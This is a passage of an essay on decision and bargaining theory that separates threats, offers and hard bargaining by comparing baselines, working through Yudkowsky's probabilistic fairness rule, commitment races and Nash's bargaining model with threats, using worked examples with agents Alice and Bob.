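Zimmerman objects to the moral baseline. He asks whether capitalist employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. If the answer depended on whether capitalism was just, people would have to settle that first, and by then nobody would care whether the employers were coercive. He also thinks that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, whereas the moral baseline says the slave owner's proposal is wrong because of a duty the owner had already broken. The moral baseline also needs a second explanation for the highwayman, whose demand is coercive on the ordinary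 baseline.

His alternative keeps the expected course of events as the baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. He argues that an offer can still coerce if the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible starting position and the person making the offer actively prevents him from having it. In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island. The owner of the island's only other factory finds the man and offers him a bad job, and the kidnapper returns the next day to offer him an equally bad one. Both jobs are better than starving, and both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

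Bob can reach the same result without a separate category of coercive offers, as long as he starts the own-plans baseline early enough. If the kidnapper took the man to get a cheap worker, then the man would still be on the mainland had the kidnapper not been thinking of a deal. The other owner did nothing to strand him, so the baseline for that owner's offer starts with the man already on the beach. Zimmerman makes a similar distinction between two prosecutors who offer plea bargains. One brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and the other brings a charge he knows is weak to frighten the defendant into a plea. Zimmerman considers only the second coercive, and he admits that saying what each prosecutor would otherwise have done requires referring to that prosecutor's intentions.

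Two cases from an editor of Zimmerman's journal are harder for a factual baseline to handle. In one, a man steals a car and offers to return it if the owner does a moderately disagreeable task. In the other, the man owns the car, takes it back from a thief, and makes the thief the same offer. The only important difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman isn't sure whether this changes the status of the offer, and says we may have to give up some intuitions. On the own-plans baseline, buying a car back from a thief who would otherwise keep it is a trade. But if he stole it partly because owners buy their cars back, it may not be, since he might not have stolen it without that prospect.

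Stevens also rejects the moral baseline. By his comparison, the slave has received an offer, because doing the task now spares him a beating, which it would not have done without the offer, and refusing leaves him no better or worse off than before. Stevens agrees that the offer is coercive but denies that this also makes it a threat.

The best argument for a moral baseline concerns responsibility. Kiener compares an employer who tells an employee to sleep with him or lose her job with one who tells her to do her work or lose it. She faces the same loss in both cases, but defenders of a moral baseline say that only the first demand coerces her. They also want to explain why coerced consent doesn't count and why people who act under coercion deserve less blame. Their opponents call this circular, because the proposal has to be judged wrong before it counts as coercive, yet the coercion is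 supposed to be what makes it wrong. But Kiener says these opponents often concede that they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent.

Dropping rights from the account doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Are Markets Coercive?* considers a view, based on Hale's work, that the power to exclude others from one's property is coercive. By the same logic, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. The own-plans baseline avoids this result because the patient would be dying whether or not the potential donor had ever thought about him. Joel Feinberg, as Kiener describes him, used no baseline and looked at how harmful the person finds the alternatives and how much pressure he feels. That doesn't help Bob distinguish between his neighbors, since he faces −10 and −20 with either one.

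Bob wants to know whether being the sort of agent who pays brings the harm on himself. He doesn't have to decide whom to blame or whether an agreement is morally binding. If the slave owner would continue the beatings regardless, a policy of refusing him prevents none of them. The factual baseline gives the right answer to Bob's question, but using it means calling a plainly unjust proposal "trade", and can also mean calling a just one "extortion". Armstrong notes that people can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion on some views of the default.

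### Agents with no shared past

Alice and Bob have never dealt with each other, so they have no status quo to continue, and they share no laws or customs that define what each is entitled to. The nonexistence baseline misjudges anything that one of them does for its own reasons and the other happens to care about. The natural baseline is therefore the outcome in which each agent pursues its own goals alone, which the simplified example set at 0.

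The no-interaction outcome is hard to compute because it never happens. Alice does take Bob into account, so he has to work out what she would have done if she hadn't. He can't infer this from what would happen if she accepted or refused. He has to imagine her reasoning without considering him, and there are several ways to do that. If she couldn't conceive of other agents, she might plan differently about many things. If she knew about them but believed they never respond to incentives, that false belief could change how she treats everyone else. Bob may predict the real Alice perfectly and still not know which of these hypothetical versions to use.

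Bob also has to decide whether the no-interaction baseline leaves out all of Alice's deals or only her deal with him. Suppose that Alice's actions would leave Bob at −2 if she dealt with nobody, but her existing deal with a third agent, Carol, leads her to act in ways that leave him at +3. If she then proposes a deal that would leave him at +1, he gains 3 compared with what he would get if she dealt with nobody, but loses 2 compared with what he would get if she dealt only with Carol.

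Zimmerman discusses a version of this problem that distinguishes removing a single act from removing every act of that type. In a perfectly competitive labor market, removing one employer's offer leaves a worker with the same choice at the same wage elsewhere. Removing all such offers might leave him with something better or with nothing. Nozick preferred to remove a single act when judging a threat of punishment, because nobody knows what the world would be like without any punishment for crimes. Single acts are harder to isolate among agents that cooperate because they think alike. If Alice reasons the same way as a thousand distant agents, supposing that she never considers deals suggests that they don't either.

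Bob also has to decide how far back to remove the influence of bargaining. Alice may have built something years ago partly because it would be useful in bargaining. If Bob starts from her present resources, he treats that leverage as part of her ordinary plans, much as the status quo baseline did with the music the neighbor started early. But if he removes everything she ever did with bargaining in mind, he has to reconstruct most of her history.

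Alice and Bob also need to choose the same baseline. If her baseline excludes all deals and his excludes only deals between the two of them, she thinks she is offering him a gain of 3, while he sees a demand that would leave him 2 worse off. He refuses, and they may lose a real surplus. Armstrong's point that people can adjust to an imperfect default assumes that they can find out what the default is. Agents that never communicate have to guess, and their best guess may be that each pursues its own goals alone, because most agents don't interact with most others.

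### Misstating the baseline

Bob's no-interaction outcome depends on what Alice would do by herself. She knows more about that than he does, and she gains if he thinks it would leave him worse off than it really would.

In the earlier deal that creates 10 units, both agents get 0 if they don't interact, so an equal division of the gain gives them 5 each. Suppose Alice falsely convinces Bob that, without the deal, she would make the thing he hates for purposes of her own, leaving him at −6. The deal then seems to create a gain of 16 units, or 8 each. Alice ends up with 8, while Bob goes from −6 to 2. Alice has gained 3 units at his expense without making a threat. Bob has the same incentive to convince her that his projects would leave her at −6. If both succeed, the apparent surplus is 22 and they again end up with 5 each, but if one exaggerates less than the other, that agent loses out.

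Armstrong gives examples of how diplomats do this. One says he needs a concession to satisfy his population, another that he may not be able to control his army once it arrives, and a third that his president is crazy. Each presents the harm as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps prevent it, and none admits to making a threat.

Alice can't send Bob a message, so she can only mislead him by being the kind of agent he would misread. If Bob predicted her perfectly, he would see why she plans to make the thing he hates, but if he predicted her less accurately, he might notice only the plan and think she wants to make it for its own sake.

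Suppose there is a chance *q* that Alice would do the harm anyway, and that otherwise she wants only leverage and would give up the plan if she foresaw a refusal. With a harm of *h* and a demand of *d*, a policy of paying saves Bob *h* − *d* if she would have done it anyway and costs him *d* if she wouldn't. Paying is better when *q* is greater than *d*/*h*. The same ratio limits how often a blackmailer can misjudge a target before refusing stops being worthwhile, because in both cases Bob weighs the demand against the chance that refusing leads to the harm. The ratio is one half for a demand of 3 and a harm of 6, as it is for the neighbor who asks 10 to stop music that does 20 in harm.

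But if Bob pays whenever *q* is above one half, he gives other agents a reason to imitate those who would do the harm anyway. Suppose 60 agents would do it anyway, and Bob can't tell them from the imitators. Paying is better for him than refusing everyone as long as there are fewer than 60 imitators. With 60 imitators, he saves 3 units on each agent who would do the harm anyway and loses 3 on each imitator, so paying leaves him no better off than refusing everyone.

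## Hard bargaining over how to split a gain

Suppose Bob has settled on a baseline of 0, which is what he would get without Alice. She proposes to keep 9 of the 10 units of surplus and give him 1. He gains 1 if he accepts and stays at 0 if he refuses, which is the pattern of a trade. Offers of 5 and 0.01 have the same pattern. Every division that gives both of them something passes the test, so the test gives Bob no reason to hold out for a better one.

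The same gap exists in an ordinary sale. *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article on decision theory, describes a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so both gain at any price in between. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner can have at most $300 of the $3,000 surplus. The article is named after a laboratory game with the same structure, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

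An agent that considers only the effects of its own act will accept $1, because $1 is better than nothing. Anyone who can predict this will never offer it more. If Bob accepts every deal that passes the test, he will always end up better off than if he had not interacted, but other agents will have no reason to leave him more than a small share of the gain.

### Walking away as pressure

Alice's demand for 9 can work only if she would turn down anything less. If Bob would agree only to an equal split, she would do better to take 5 than to get nothing, so she has to commit to refusing 5, just as she would have to commit to carrying out a threat for it to work.

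If the default is an equal split, Alice's demand meets all four of Armstrong's requirements for extortion. If Bob surrenders, Alice gets 9, her best outcome, and Bob gets 1 instead of the 5 he would get by default. If Alice walks away, both get 0, which is worse for Bob than the default and worse for Alice than either the default or dropping her demand.

This supports an argument that negotiation and extortion are the same thing when two parties are dividing a surplus. Neither party has the 10 units before the deal, and either can destroy them by refusing. Each uses that power to get a larger share. The more Bob stands to gain from the deal, the more Alice can hurt him by withholding it. Someone who thinks Bob is entitled to 5 units will see Alice's demand for 9 as an attempt to take 4 from him.

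The reply is that Bob never had those 5 units. If the default is no interaction, neither surrender nor resistance leaves Bob worse off, so two of Armstrong's requirements fail. A reputation for giving in to threats can push Bob below 0. With a reputation for accepting small shares, he would still gain something from every partner, though less than he could have had.

But the argument is right that the pressure works in the same way. Alice gains from insisting on 9 only if Bob yields, so Bob can discourage her with a policy of refusing, just as he can discourage threats. He also has to be able to accept reasonable offers, though, so he needs a second point of comparison, somewhere above 0, to tell which offers are worth resisting.

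### Yudkowsky's fairness rule

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a fair outcome as this second point. In its example, two agents, one of them named Bob, can read each other's source code and play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With Bob's total written first, cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout, which is what happens with no deal, gives (8, 8).

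Suppose Alice will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as Bob cooperates in all four. He would get 9 and she would get 14. If he refuses, she will defect in every round and both will get 8. The greedy deal leaves Bob 1 better off than no deal, so it passes the test. Yudkowsky thinks Bob should obviously refuse it anyway. If Bob accepted, agents who could read his code would offer him only this deal, and he would never get the 12 each that comes from both sides cooperating in every round.

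Bob could refuse everything below 12, but then he could not make a deal with anyone who honestly disagreed with him about what is fair. Suppose Alice thinks the fair outcome is (11, 13). To her, Bob's insistence on (12, 12) looks like a demand for more than his share. If both hold out, they get (8, 8). If Bob accepts (11, 13), he rewards her for having a standard that favors her.

Yudkowsky proposes that Bob can safely accept (10, 11) instead, where Bob gets 10 and Alice gets 11. This is worse for Bob than (11, 13), but Alice gets less than the 12 she would have had if she had agreed with him. She can accept it for the same reason, since Bob gets less than the 11 she thinks he should have had. Both do better than at (8, 8).

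| Outcome | Bob | Alice | Alice compared with the 12 Bob considers fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair by Bob's standard | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Greedy deal | 9 | 14 | +2 |
| Fair by Alice's standard | 11 | 13 | +1 |
| Acceptable compromise | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| No deal | 8 | 8 | −4 |

The last column shows why Bob can safely accept less than his fair payoff only if the greedy party also ends up below its own. Bob gives up 1 at (11, 13) and 2 at (10, 11), but only (11, 13) gives other agents a reason to claim more. If every standard of fairness more demanding than Bob's brings an agent less than 12, the agent gains nothing by adopting one before they deal in order to exploit him. An agent that sincerely holds such a standard can still make a deal with him, though both end up with slightly less than 12.

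(Yudkowsky's figures are illustrative. In the game as he describes it, Alice can get at most about 12.7 if Bob gets 11, even if they choose between patterns of play at random.)

Bob can extend this into a list of deals he would accept, starting with the one he considers fair. Each later deal is worse for both parties. Yudkowsky gives an example list that begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and suggests stopping well short of the no-deal outcome if the terms become too lopsided. The other agent makes a list based on what it considers fair, and unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should find a deal that both can accept.

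Under the rule he and others wrote on a whiteboard at a workshop, an agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if the other agent does too. If bargaining fails, it should do worse than the no-deal outcome only if the other agent does too. The first part deals with how the agents split a gain, which a comparison with no interaction doesn't settle. The second part rules out giving in to blackmail, which would leave the victim worse off than with no deal and the blackmailer better off.

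*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a formal procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, though it may be exploiting others. The procedure takes the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one where no player could do better without another doing worse. To guarantee that such an outcome exists, the post restricts what can count as a fair set. Roughly, whatever the other players do, each player must have some response that it would consider fair to itself, and these responses must not change abruptly as the others' actions change.

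One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players would get 1 by cooperating. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get a further 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome they both accept gives each about 0.77. Each ends up about 0.23 worse off than if both had cooperated, because both wanted only 0.1 more than an equal share.

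### Accepting at random

Bob can use a list of compromises only if Alice is willing to consider them. If her offer is final, he can create a compromise by accepting it only some of the time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that Bob accept (11, 13) with 80% probability. Alice would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what Bob considers fair, and Bob would expect 10.4. But this would leave Alice indifferent between his standard and her own, so Bob should slightly lower the probability.

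The same reasoning works for the surplus of 10 units. Suppose Bob thinks 5 each is fair and Alice offers him some amount *x* less than 5. She gets 10 − *x* if he accepts and 0 if he refuses. If he accepts with probability *a*, she expects *a* × (10 − *x*). Bob wants this to be less than the 5 she would get from a fair offer, so *a* must be below 5/(10 − *x*). For example, an offer of 1 would leave her with 9, so he accepts it with a probability just under 5/9.

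| Alice offers | Alice keeps | Bob accepts with probability just under | Bob expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

Alice expects just under 5 from every offer in the table. *Ultimatum Game*, which credits the rule to Yudkowsky, rounds the acceptance rate for a $4 offer to 83%, so the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. Ideally, the proposer's expected gain keeps falling slightly as the offer gets worse for the responder.

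Bob expects much less than 5 from a low offer. He would get more from that offer by always accepting it, but then Alice would have no reason to offer more. If he refused everything below 5, he would be just as hard to exploit, but he would get nothing from a partner who sincerely thought 4.99 was fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay that restates the rule for a split of 10, cautions against retaliating by wiping out the proposer's whole expected gain, because an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

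Bob sets the probability by dividing what Alice would gain from a fair deal by what she would gain from the deal she offers. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale chosen for her utilities, so he can apply the rule without comparing his utilities with hers. But he needs to know how much she stands to gain and what she will have if he refuses.

Yudkowsky warns that selling a buyer only half as many paperclips at a lower, less fair price is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer next door for the rest. If Alice could get 4 from another partner after a refusal, Bob would need to keep 9*a* + 4(1 − *a*) below 5, where *a* is the probability that he accepts her offer of 1. He could then accept it less than one time in five. Her alternative would also reduce the surplus from trading with Bob from 10 to 6, so he might have to reconsider whether she should end up with only 5.

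The rule also works only if Alice gets one chance. If Bob judged each offer separately, she could offer 1 and then, if he refused, offer 5. She would get 9 in about five cases out of nine and 5 in the rest, or roughly 7.2 on average. Agents that never communicate don't make successive offers, but a similar problem arises if Alice can predict the result of Bob's random draw as well as its probability. She will then offer 1 when she knows he will accept and 5 when she knows he won't, which also gets her about 7.2 on average. Bob therefore needs randomness that Alice cannot predict, though she must be able to predict the policy that uses it.

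### Whether punishing greed is blackmail

When Bob refuses an offer of 4, he loses 4 units and Alice loses 6, and he follows this policy because of its effect on her offers. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that using such punishment instead of a gentler method "seems to be pure blackmail", though he went on to defend it. Under the gentler method, which Armstrong had proposed in the same discussion, each player states what it considers a fair division and then receives what the other considers fair for it. Alice thinks Bob should get 11 and Bob thinks Alice should get 12, so the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both than the (10, 11) in Yudkowsky's example.

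Armstrong's method gives players no direct reason to exaggerate, because a player's claim affects only the other player's payoff. One reader described it as Yudkowsky's method with the penalty set to zero. Another worked out that if both players used Yudkowsky's method and chose their lists to lose as little as possible, they would end up almost exactly at Armstrong's outcome, each with a vanishingly small penalty.

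Bob's refusals are not threats in the sense used here, because they leave Alice at 0, where she would have been without him. They look like blackmail only when compared with what Armstrong's method would have given her, just as her demand for 9 looks like extortion when compared with an equal split.

Replies to Armstrong focused on how his method makes each player indifferent to what the other gets. If Bob thinks 5 each is fair, Alice gets 5 whether she allows him 5 or 1, so she loses nothing by allowing him 1. The commenter who had called the punishment blackmail imagined "pirates", who maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other party. Other players might put a small positive value on doing harm. Even a tiny penalty for lowering Bob's payoff would deter pirates, but without one they would give him as little as they could. Another commenter asked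 whether Alice could threaten Bob, since she can lower his payoff at no loss to herself, and a reply agreed that she could. Armstrong had already acknowledged that his outcome leaves room for further negotiation, and that this negotiation could include blackmail.

Yudkowsky replies by considering a population of agents. Suppose everyone uses Armstrong's method and thinks 5 each is fair. Alice can change her claim to 8 for herself and 2 for her partner without losing anything, because her partners still allow her 5. She gains if even one partner would let her have 8. Every other agent has the same reason to change. When two agents who have changed their claims meet, each allows the other only 2, and they waste 6 of the 10 units. A penalty for greedy claims prevents this if it exceeds what an agent can gain from the few partners who would give in.

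*Ultimatum Game* gives figures for how large the penalty has to be. If responders accept $3 70% of the time, a proposer who offers $3 expects $4.90, 10 cents less than from an even split. But some responders may be "doves" who accept $3 90% of the time, and a proposer expects $6.30 from them. If more than 1 in 14 responders are doves and the proposer can't tell which ones, offering $3 earns more on average than an even split. The other responders then have to refuse more often than the basic rule requires to keep the low offer unprofitable.

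People do refuse low offers more often than that. In one set of experimental results in the article, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A proposer would therefore expect $4.80 from offering $5, $4.74 from offering $4 and only $3.15 from offering $3. The article suggests that refusing this often may make sense in a population with some doves. It also reports that people are far more willing to accept $2 when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. Dislike of unequal outcomes alone would not explain this difference, but it makes sense if people refuse in order to discourage proposers who could have offered more. The comparison with the theory is limited because the participants, unlike the theory's agents, can't read one another's minds.

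A heavier penalty protects better against greed but wastes more when the disagreement is honest. The commenter who introduced the pirates defended this form of blackmail by arguing that the target loses nothing by complying and the punisher loses almost nothing by imposing the penalty. He called such punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation and expected it to shrink toward zero among intelligent agents that can fully read one another's decision procedures. His prediction seems right for pirates, whom any penalty will deter, but it is less convincing for a population with many doves, where a penalty near zero would leave greed profitable.

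Some waste may be unavoidable. *Ultimatum Game* reports that Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response to a proof by Armstrong. Armstrong showed that if a bargaining method always reaches an outcome where neither party can gain without the other losing, it gives agents a reason to lie about their utilities. The commenter who proposed the 80% rule suggested giving what the two agents waste to a third agent. The third agent gains by joining, and the other two still can't profit from exaggerating. But one of those two might bribe the third agent to return part of its gain, and if a deal already includes everyone, nobody is left to receive the waste.

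### Demands that cannot both be met

Random acceptance works only if Bob sticks to it even when he predicts that Alice has committed to demanding $9 of the $10. If he gives in to committed agents, she has an incentive to commit. Bob can have the same incentive. If Alice considers only the effects of her own act, she will offer him $9 when he predictably rejects anything less, because a dollar is better than nothing. Each side therefore gains by committing first and leaving the other to adapt.

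Hard bargaining creates a commitment race, in which agents commit early to avoid having to adapt to another agent's commitment. For agents that never meet, committing early mostly means settling on a policy before working out what the other will do, rather than acting at an earlier time. An agent that thinks longer might choose better terms, but it might also discover that the other has already committed to a large share and feel forced to accept what is left.

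The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

If Alice and Bob each lock in a demand for 6 of their 10 units, the demands total 12 and both agents get 0. Each demand passes the test when judged separately, because it would have left the other agent with 4. Neither agent threatened to push the other below its no-interaction outcome, but together they destroyed the entire surplus. An agent that identified threats by the destruction of value would mistake this hard bargaining for a threat.

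Making the commitments revocable might not solve the problem. Each AI could demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might expect others to exploit this exception by making high demands and waiting for it to back down. An AI that expected this would keep its unconditional commitment, and the other AI might do the same.

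Suppose agents meet in pairs to split a surplus of 10. Rigid agents always demand 6, while flexible agents share equally with one another and accept 4 from a rigid agent. Two rigid agents get nothing. If a fraction *r* of agents are rigid, a rigid agent gets 6(1 − *r*) on average and a flexible one gets 5 − *r*. Rigid agents do better whenever *r* is below one fifth, so their share should grow to that level. Everyone then averages 4.8, and 1 meeting in 25 destroys the whole surplus.

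If the flexible agents accept 4 with a probability just under 5/6, a rigid agent averages slightly less than 5 from each of them and gets nothing from other rigid agents. It always does worse than a flexible agent, so there is no incentive to become rigid. But this assumes that agents choose whether to be rigid by predicting how others will respond. If the rigid agents would demand 6 regardless, a flexible agent averages about 3.33 from each of them by accepting with that probability, and would get 4 by always accepting.

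*Ultimatum Game* considers a robot programmed to reject anything below $9. If someone designed the robot this way to get more money, the proposer should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that it gets less than $5 on average. A proposer who always paid would encourage other agents to turn themselves into similar robots. But nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't change what fields yield. Bob likewise has to judge whether a partner who won't budge is holding out to get more or would do the same however he responded, and she has a reason to mislead him.

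The rule is still an informal proposal. According to the article, nobody has derived a solution from first principles for two agents that both reason about each other in this way. Saying that each agent does what it would have committed itself to do doesn't settle which of them should take the other's commitment as given.

### Where a standard of fairness could come from

Bob needs a standard of fairness before he can use Yudkowsky's rule for responding to unfair offers. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome, because utilities have no shared scale on which to measure an even split. He hoped that working out how to use such a solution would give clues about what it should be.

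Bargaining theory has several candidate rules for splitting a gain. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal acceptable to both. Neither depends on the scale chosen for each party's utilities. Under both, each party gets 5 units of the simple surplus of 10.

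The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ if Alice and Bob are splitting 10 units and Bob can benefit from only 4. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives Bob 4 and Alice 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 10 for Alice and 4 for Bob. That fraction is five sevenths, so Alice gets about 7.14 and Bob about 2.86. If each agent commits to the solution it prefers, they demand 11.14 units in total and get nothing, although neither has invented a standard to exploit the other. With random acceptance, Bob would accept the offer of 2.86 about 84% of the time.

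The test can't settle whether Bob should get 2.86 or 4, because both are better for him than nothing. The parties can measure their gains relative to the no-interaction outcome, but they need a further principle to decide how large each gain should be. Both bargaining solutions also measure gains relative to the disagreement outcome, so Alice could change the resulting split if she could use a threat to lower Bob's payoff in that outcome.

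## Trading partners who threaten to produce what the other disvalues

Alice can get better terms by making disagreement worse for Bob. John Nash added this possibility to his bargaining theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) describes the two stages of his model. First, each player declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and these declarations determine the disagreement outcome. The players then choose the best joint plan and share its gains over that outcome.

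If the players can transfer payoffs to each other, Alice gets half of (surplus + her disagreement payoff − Bob's disagreement payoff), and Bob gets the rest. In the plain version of the example, both disagreement payoffs are 0, so each gets 5.

Suppose Alice will spend 1 unit on making the thing Bob hates if they fail to agree, and that this lowers his payoff by 6. Disagreement then leaves them at −1 and −6, or −7 in total. Agreement is worth 10, which is 17 more than disagreement, and each of them gets half of that gain on top of their disagreement payoff. Alice ends up with 7.5 and Bob with 2.5, which are the terms of the mixed offer.

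| Harm to Bob if they fail to agree | Cost to Alice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

When the threatened harm to Bob is 16, he gives up the whole surplus and 2.5 units of his own. Each extra unit of harm to Bob moves half a unit from him to Alice, and each extra unit of harm to Alice moves half a unit back. Alice therefore gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt Bob more than it would hurt her. Bob ends up below 0 when that difference is larger than the surplus.

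The formula also covers cases with no surplus. Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, considers a player who gains an option she doesn't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. She should be able to demand $500 for not using it.

These figures don't depend on using Nash's rule. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the main theories of bargaining with threats all agree when two players have full information and can make side payments. Their own calculation gives each player half of the best total, then has the weaker player compensate the stronger one. They judge strength by a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Alice's threat would leave her 5 units ahead of Bob, at −1 against −6, so he pays her half of that lead.

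### Zero is not a turning point for Alice

As the harm grows, the deal turns from a trade into a mixed offer and then into extortion, but Alice is doing the same thing throughout. The refuse comparison changes as soon as she makes any threat, because declining would leave Bob below 0. The accept comparison doesn't show a loss until the harm passes 11.

Alice's incentive to threaten has no such turning point. Threatening 6 units of harm gains her 2.5 units over an equal split, threatening 11 gains her 5, and threatening 16 gains her 7.5. If Bob agrees to anything that leaves him above 0, he still rewards every threat up to that point. A larger surplus lets her make larger threats. If the deal were worth 100 units, she could threaten him with 61 units of harm at a loss of 1 unit to herself, and he would get 20 instead of 50, though the accept comparison would still show a large gain.

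Nash's formula uses only what happens if the players agree and what happens if they don't. It leaves out the no-interaction outcome, so it treats a refusal to help the same way as an act of harm. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the model to many players and apply it to an official whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. They find that the official's position is worth 25% of the total output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%.

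The official's share is the same whether he provides something people need or blocks people who would have managed without him. Refusing is only hard bargaining in the first case, because it leaves people where they would have been without him, but it is a threat in the second. His share does fall if refusing also hurts him. If a groundless refusal carries an expected punishment worth half of the lost output, his share drops from 25% to about 6%.

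A player can also have an advantage without any obviously harmful option. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players get 2 and 1 if they coordinate on the first player's favorite plan, and 1 and 2 if they coordinate on the second's. If each insists on their own favorite, they get −1 and −2. If each plays their part in the other's favorite, they get −2 and −1. By insisting on her plan, the first player finishes 1 ahead of the second whatever he does, even though the game looks symmetrical and either player can guarantee an average of 0. The best total is 3, so Nash's formula gives her 2 and him 1.

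### A trade and an extortion payment in one offer

The mixed offer is equivalent to two separate deals. In one, Alice and Bob split the 10 units equally. In the other, which creates no surplus, Bob gives Alice 2.5 units not to carry out her threat. Together these leave her with 7.5 and him with 2.5. Kohlberg and Neyman make this additivity one of their axioms: if the same players play two unrelated games, each should get the sum of what they should get in the two games separately.

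If Alice proposed the deals separately, Bob could accept the equal split and recognize the payment as extortion, because he would end up at −2.5 if he paid and −6 if he refused. When she combines them, his gain from the trade masks his loss from the payment. Any extortionist who also has something to sell can use this method to make her demand pass the accept comparison.

Bob can't always separate the two parts, though. To work out that he is giving up 2.5 for safety, he has to know that he would have received 5 without the threat. If Alice would have held out for 7.5 anyway, he has lost nothing to the threat so far. He can't learn which terms she would have settled for by comparing the offer with no interaction, so he needs a standard of fairness or a prediction of how she would have bargained without the threat.

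Philosophers disagree about which proposals count as throffers, Steiner's term for these mixtures. Kristján Kristjánsson includes any final proposal that closes off the alternatives. For him, "You'll get candy if you fetch the paper" is an offer, but "you'll get candy only if you fetch the paper" is a throffer, because it puts an obstacle in the way of getting candy. On this account, Alice makes a throffer even if she only insists on 7.5 units and would otherwise walk away, which removes the distinction Bob needs between insistence and a threat.

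Michael Rhodes defines throffers more narrowly, by why the recipient would agree. The proposal has to contain something the recipient wants as well as something he fears. Someone who pays $10,000 to suppress information that would lead to his arrest is not responding to a throffer, because paying has no appeal apart from the threat. Bob's 2.5 units do have some appeal. Rhodes also thought it difficult or even impossible to tell whether the recipient of a throffer acts because of the threat or the offer.

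Bob would prefer 2.5 to nothing even without a threat, so the offer alone makes agreement better for him than no deal. The threat increases what he stands to lose by holding out for 5.

Workfare programs, which reduce people's benefits if they turn down work or education, show how a proposal's label depends on the baseline. If the benefits would otherwise have continued and the recipient likes the job, the proposal is a mixed offer. If the benefits were about to end anyway, a job that comes with continued benefits is simply an offer.

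### What Bob risks if they fail to agree

In Nash's model the players always agree, so nobody carries out a threat. Suppose negotiations fail with probability *f*, perhaps because one agent predicts the other badly. Bob then expects 2.5 × (1 − *f*) − 6 × *f*, which is above 0 only if *f* is less than about 29%. Alice does better by making the threat than by offering an equal split with the same risk of failure if *f* is below about 71%. Between these two figures, the threat benefits Alice but leaves Bob worse off on average than he would be with no interaction. The accept comparison doesn't show this because it includes only what Bob gets if they agree.

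Bob can also deliberately refuse unfair offers some of the time, as Yudkowsky's rule recommends. If Alice offered 2.5 without a threat, he would accept just under two thirds of the time and get about 1.67 on average. Under the threat, Alice also loses 1 unit each time he refuses, so he can accept about 71% of the time and still leave her, on average, with less than the 5 she would get from a fair offer. But Bob now loses 6 each time he refuses, so he averages about 0. At a harm of 11, where Alice offers him nothing, he would average about −5. The rule still gives Alice no reason to make the threat, but Bob can lose a lot if she makes it anyway.

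Alice's threat also depends on her ability to commit to it. Kalai and Kalai quote Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 distinction between variable and fixed threats. Variable threats let each player choose among several ways of retaliating and commit to one, while under fixed threats the situation determines what happens if the players don't agree. When agents can't commit to harm, only fixed threats remain, and the split returns to 5 and 5.

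Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can make contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's one-time game. Alice and Bob have no later rounds, so the outcome depends entirely on whether he predicts that she would follow her policy to the end.

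### When both can do harm

Suppose Bob can also spend 1 unit to harm Alice by 6 units. If they fail to agree and both carry out their threats, each loses 7. Their disagreement payoffs are equal again, so the formula returns to a split of 5 and 5.

The deal looks the same as a trade between two agents who can't hurt each other, and it passes the accept comparison for both. But if negotiations fail, the two lose 14 units between them on top of the 10 units of surplus they would have lost without the threats. If negotiations fail 10% of the time, each expects 3.8 units instead of 4.5. Once the chance of failure exceeds about 42%, both would be better off not interacting.

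Even so, each has a reason to acquire the ability to do harm. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob can't do harm | Bob can do harm |
|---|---|---|
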